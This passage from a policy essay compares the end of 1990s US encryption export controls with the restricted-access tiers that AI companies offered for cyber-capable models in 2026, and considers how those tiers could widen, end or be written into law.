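Diffie and Landau consider this a clever compromise between business and the intelligence agencies. A company could export Windows NT with strong encryption, but custom-built telephone switches stayed under export controls, and national telephone systems were the main target of American interception.

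In June 2000 the European Union went further, announcing that it would end encryption export controls among its members and a group of close partners, including the United States. The US government matched this in July. The October rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government customers for exports to the EU and eight other countries. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* still lists reviews, reports and licences for government buyers as the basis of US policy for the rest of the world.

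### Which explanation fits the dates

People have credited the end of the controls to at least five causes. Each implies something different about when officials should have given way.

| Explanation | When the controls should have loosened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign competition | As foreign products multiplied, or when other governments freed their exporters | Hundreds of foreign products were on sale by 1997, two years before the main change. The US matched the EU within weeks in 2000 |
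| Industry pressure on Congress | When a bill had a serious chance | The White House gave way as SAFE headed for the House floor |
| The courts | Soon after the government lost a case | The announcement came four months after Bernstein won his appeal, but a year after the 56-bit concession |
| Online commerce | Gradually from the mid-1990s, starting with businesses that handled money online | Banks came first in 1997, then online merchants in 1998, then nearly everyone |
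| Agencies with other methods | Once the agencies had those methods, with little protest from them | The NSA approved the changes of 2000 |

Pressure on Congress best fits the September 1999 announcement, but a scheduled review partly explains its date. When the White House announced its changes on 16 September 1998, it promised to review the policy after a year, and the 1999 announcement came exactly a year later. The bill therefore explains how much the administration gave up better than when it did so.

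Historians of the dispute also tend to stress industry's role. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic article about the end of key escrow, argues that the decisive factor was companies' warning that escrow would hold back the US technology sector's global growth. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the NSA Stopped Trying to Prevent the Spread of Encryption* reports that Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, thinks the need to export, especially for online commerce, drove companies to win over Congress. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* credits companies, privacy groups and technical experts, who worked together for years. These accounts are compatible, since the experts supplied arguments that the companies could use.

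The courts are probably why the rule treated source code leniently. After the new rules came out, the government asked the court to declare Daniel Bernstein's case moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide. The court agreed, and the government avoided a possible defeat in the Supreme Court. But a ruling about a programmer's right to publish source code gave officials little reason to lift controls on a finished product such as a browser.

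Foreign competition is hard to separate from industry pressure because companies cited foreign rivals whenever they lobbied. If competition alone had ended the controls, we would expect them to have changed several years earlier. But it explains the July 2000 change well, since the administration had already promised in the January rule to keep American exporters from being at a disadvantage if the EU freed its own.

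The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the 1999 decision to relax encryption controls did minimal damage to intelligence collection because very few people used encryption, which was expensive and slowed computers down. The spread of the internet then gave the agencies a "golden age". This evidence comes largely from hindsight, and officials in 1999 could not have known all of it. Diffie and Landau offer an explanation closer to the time. Officials had defended the controls in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals shifted towards giving police access to particular suspects' messages under a court order. The intelligence agencies wanted to search foreign traffic secretly and in bulk, and they argued less for controls as the proposals became less useful to them.

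Online commerce seems to be the underlying reason the controls ended. Weak encryption had been a specialist's complaint, but it became a business cost for every company that sold over the internet, and those companies got Congress to take the problem seriously. The agencies also resisted less, which made it easier for the White House to give way when it did.

### The contest after 2000

The controls did not return after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Diffie and Landau note in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the NSA had accepted the changes of 2000 knowing that it would not be able to read some traffic.

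The NSA had meanwhile pursued other ways to read encrypted messages. In 2013 newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The main findings, which The Stringer's *The U.S. Secret State* quotes from *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, were that the NSA had used covert measures to influence international encryption standards, searched for keys with supercomputers, and worked secretly with technology companies and internet providers. It had also found ways into some encryption chips, in some cases because the manufacturers had inserted back doors for it.

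Foreign buyers in the 1990s could learn from the export rules that their keys were short, but they had no warning of a weakness in a standard or a chip. When the public won a debate about what companies could sell, it had not learned what the agencies were doing to the products.

Police demands also returned when phones and messaging services began encrypting everything by default. Roll Call's *Common Defense* (2015) describes how the Obama administration gave up "half-hearted efforts" to get a law requiring companies to provide access. Britain used an order instead of a new law, secretly telling Apple in early 2025 to make encrypted iCloud backups accessible. In February Apple withdrew the feature from British users rather than weaken it. A senior US official said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order covering only British users'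 data.

Because Apple runs the service, it could withdraw the feature, and Britain could put pressure on the company. Nobody could have served such an order on the volunteers who spread PGP. Companies that host AI models are in a position much more like Apple's, so governments could still pressure them if formal limits on AI access ended.

### How an AI tier can end

An access tier could end or change in at least five ways. The first year has produced clear examples of three of them.

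A company can widen access until few legitimate users are left out. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, set out a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and called it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic gave access to about 50 chosen organisations in April and let individuals apply in October. By then Project Glasswing had helped to uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Since August Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. The volunteers who work on that software often could not pay for a strong model.

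The exceptions to the encryption controls grew from banks to insurers to online shops, until the White House saw no point in keeping lists of who was exempt. If AI companies continue to widen their lowest tiers in a similar way, those tiers may eventually require little more than registration. Registration would still deter some criminals, because they would have to give their names.

A company can also add safeguards to the restricted model and release it to everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. When Anthropic first previewed Mythos, it said that wider access would depend on better safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safeguards mattered because Mythos could write attacks quickly, taking only 31 minutes in a recent test to write one for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Releasing a model with safeguards ends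 the restriction for most users, but the restricted tier remains for the security work that the safeguards block.

Open-weight models can overtake a restricted one. In June Anthropic expected models with Mythos-level hacking skills to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Less than four months later, the company wrote that such models had arrived with GLM-5.3. It kept its restricted-access programme, and a week later extended it to many more applicants, now offering Mythos 5.1.

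No tier has clearly been withdrawn because of a breach yet. The leak of Mythos Preview in April was serious enough to justify withdrawal, but in June Anthropic roughly quadrupled the number of organisations in Glasswing. The closest case came that same month, when Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos after a jailbreak, but it did so because of a government order, and both models came back. Theft of a model's weights would be different, because shutting the tier would cut off honest users without affecting the thief.

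Finally, a legislature could write tiers into law. So far they rest mainly on the companies' own terms, and President Trump's executive order of June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The US government already has an informal role in one tier, because it reviews every application for Specialized Access with Anthropic. Such arrangements could become law with few changes. But a law need not make tiers permanent. SAFE would have loosened the encryption controls, and Congress could likewise require companies to admit anyone who meets published criteria.

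### A fixed limit and a moving one

The old export limit was a fixed key length of 40 bits, so every improvement in computers made the permitted products weaker. In 1992, according to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month. By early 1996, a cheap add-on card had cut that to hours. The limit stayed at 40 bits for most products until 1998, when officials raised it to a level that was already too low.

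An AI tier has no such number. It usually covers the newest model, so it moves whenever the company releases one. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April and GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, and had released another two restricted models by early November. Anthropic promises that each of its tiers will include "new models moving forward", so approved users do not have to apply again for each release. A company can also use a new release to tighten access, as OpenAI did by requiring separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

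Suppose a company releases a stronger restricted model every three months, and an equal open-weight model follows each one after six months. These figures are invented, though the lag is within the range that researchers have measured. Over two years:

- The company releases nine models, in months 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 24.
- By month 24, outsiders can download equals of the seven models released up to month 18.
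- Vetted users are still six months ahead, exactly as they were when the first open-weight equal appeared.

By this calculation, the moving tier holds up better than the 40-bit limit. It keeps giving vetted users something that attackers lack, whereas by 1998 the export limit mostly gave attackers an easier target. But the tier depends on the company's lead, while the 40-bit limit did not depend on the United States being ahead in cipher design, which it was not. If rivals caught up completely, or Chinese laboratories published models as strong as the newest American ones, the tier would give vetted users no advantage, however often the company updated it.

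The same example shows how a tier could outlive its purpose. Seven of the nine models would no longer give an attacker anything new. If the company still made people prove their identity before using those seven for security work, it would inconvenience defenders for almost no benefit. This harm would be harder to expose than it was in the 1990s, when EFF embarrassed the officials who had called DES safe by building a machine that broke a 56-bit key. A critic could show that a free model now matches last year's restricted one, but the company could answer that this year's model is more dangerous.

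A company could prevent this by reviewing each block separately and lifting it on older models once an open-weight model can do the same work. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks already follows similar reasoning. But a hosted model may be much easier to use than an equally capable open-weight model that needs a rack of expensive hardware, so the block may be worth keeping a little longer to hinder unskilled attackers.

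The companies' incentives also differ from those of the 1990s. Software vendors lost sales because of the export rules and spent years lobbying against them, which probably did more than anything else to end the controls. Anthropic and OpenAI can change their own tiers without persuading Congress, and both have widened them repeatedly in less than a year. But they earn money from the customers they approve, and people would blame them if they opened a model too soon. The lobbying therefore falls to defenders without access, few of whom have anything like Microsoft's influence.
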